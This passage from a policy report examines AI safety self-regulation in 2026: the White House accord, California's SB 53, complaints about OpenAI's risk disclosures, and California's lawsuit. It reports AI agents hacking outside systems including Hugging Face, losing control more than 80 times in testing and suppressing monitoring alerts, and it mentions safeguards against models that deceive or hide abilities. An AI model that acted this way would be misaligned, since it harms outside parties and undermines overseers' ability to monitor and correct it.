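For anyone hoping to use public pressure, the most important gap is that none of the four steps requires the company to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee. The public might never hear about a damning audit. Journalists then couldn't compare what the company promised with what the auditor found, as they had compared promises with practice when system cards were missing.

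### Since the signing

Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Scribner and colleagues reported that he expected to choose an "AI czar" within three or four days. The agreement would give an overseer no power to punish a company, but an overseer with the president's support could still embarrass one.

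METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic's risk report are the clearest example of how the third step could work in practice. But METR and Anthropic had begun working together well before the signing, so the accord probably didn't lead to the reviews. The accord also doesn't settle whether a company may redact an auditor's evidence, as Anthropic did in November.

It is less clear what the other five companies have done. A company that hires a respected auditor has good reason to announce it, so a long silence would suggest that it hasn't hired one.

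The auditing industry responded within six weeks. Besides the two articles by auditors, partners at the accounting firm EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, advice for company directors, in early November (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). Desai also described a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a standard review of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. These firms evidently expect AI companies to buy audits, but this doesn't show that the six signatories have bought any.

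### Arguments over self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed laws. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said technological progress had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

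A pledge can be faster than a law. The companies signed this one 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, while Congress was deadlocked over legislation that Trump opposed. A joint pledge also puts a careful company at less of a disadvantage, provided the others keep their word.

But the companies' record gives little reason to rely on that. Four of the six signatories had already weakened or dropped promises to pause dangerous work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. If that account is right, employees noticed the danger and executives overruled them, a problem that more internal controls alone would not fix. A board committee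 might fix it, if it heard the warnings and was willing to stop the work.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" and expected hacking incidents to have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. He may be too pessimistic about voluntary steps, since Anthropic gave METR access without a law requiring it. But Anthropic wanted a reviewer, and audits matter most at companies that do not want to be reviewed.

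The people at the White House also disagreed about what they had achieved. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the work finished. The accord would be useful as a first draft of a law, but it is a weak substitute for one because the companies wrote it, choose their own auditors and can keep the results private.

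### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it. The reason for this approach, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), is that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report also found that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

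Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considered that a mistake.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also connected the request with the hack, so it looks as though embarrassment changed the company's mind.

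But OpenAI had begun to change its position earlier. On 2 June, seven weeks before it disclosed the break-in, it proposed a federal framework based on state laws including SB 53, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The break-in may explain why OpenAI wanted a tougher law in August, but not why it had stopped opposing the existing one. A company already paying for new safeguards also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for them.

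### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first accusation under the new law in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the company's Preparedness Framework, this rating called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

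OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI may have always intended this reading, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out a complicated deception. But it published the clarification in the safety report released with the model, so readers of the framework could not have known about the exception before OpenAI relied on it.

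The Midas Project argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that these commitments tend to give way when they conflict with shipping a model, and complained that companies write the standards that others judge them by. SB 53 doesn't address the second problem and could make it worse, because a company can now break the law more easily if its promises are precise. xAI replaced its numerical limits with the word "acceptable" six months after the law took effect.

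### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint is simpler, because it concerns something that anyone can look for. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new document to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for four categories:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
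- loss of control

OpenAI wrote that it would assess each new model in all four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each, with different safeguards for each tier. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had found no published tiers. The system cards for GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September listed no tier in any category.

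OpenAI said it was "confident" it was complying with the law and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed all three models under the Preparedness Framework and given GPT-6 Astra the framework's highest rating for hacking.

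Outsiders therefore lost little information about hacking because of the missing tier. The tier's absence mattered more for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for that risk, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI had published some relevant results for GPT-6 Astra, but without a tier, outsiders couldn't tell which safeguards the company had promised to use. The omission came in the same summer as the Hugging Face break-in.

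OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. The dispute would then be about whether it also had to publish them, and OpenAI did not address this in its reply to Fortune.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million each. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court treated each system card as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier. At the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion, so even the larger fine would be at most 0.04% of that amount. A court finding that OpenAI broke a safety law is a bigger risk to the company than the fine, because customers and other governments would notice.

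Adding the tiers would take OpenAI almost no work if it has done the assessments, so public pressure should be able to win this kind of demand. Anyone can check whether it has worked by looking for tiers in the cards OpenAI published after 14 September, including the one for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. If the tiers first appear in one of those cards, that would be strong evidence that outside pressure changed the company's reporting. That pressure might not have come from the Midas Project, however, because OpenAI had also received a subpoena from the state by the end of September.

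### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, sent a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in would have been reason enough to investigate, and the lawsuit is not an official ruling on the Midas Project's complaint.

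California Attorney General Bonta also relied on older laws. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair-competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

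Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

These are one side's claims. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

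Bonta used some of OpenAI's own reports against it, citing its October disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and a later report that more capable models were harder to supervise. Other companies might decide to publish less as a result, as some people feared after the reaction to Claude Opus 4. But the lawsuit also makes withholding information riskier, because Bonta's investigation found more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed, and he publicised the difference.

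The financial penalties could be small. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, though it might count them differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order changes to its practices, either of which could cost far more than the penalties.

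If Bonta wins, a company that advertised an independent audit under the White House accord but never got one might face a similar claim of misleading the public. The accord's vague language would make such a claim harder to prove.

### New York and Illinois

Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

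Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| | In force from | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Promised, with no legal penalty |
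| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Required every year from 2028 |

Under the accord, audits would therefore begin more than a year before any of these laws requires them. Companies could use that time to agree on demanding standards, which would make the Illinois audits more useful, or to get regulators used to weak ones.

Public opinion's role in passing the three laws is harder to trace than its role in the accord. The Hugging Face break-in cannot have started any of them, because California acted in 2025 and OpenAI's proposal of 2 June 2026 already mentioned the New York and Illinois measures. Older worries about AI may have helped, but legislators also had California's example to copy, and Congress had failed to act. Anger over the break-in is more likely to affect amendments, such as those OpenAI requested in August.
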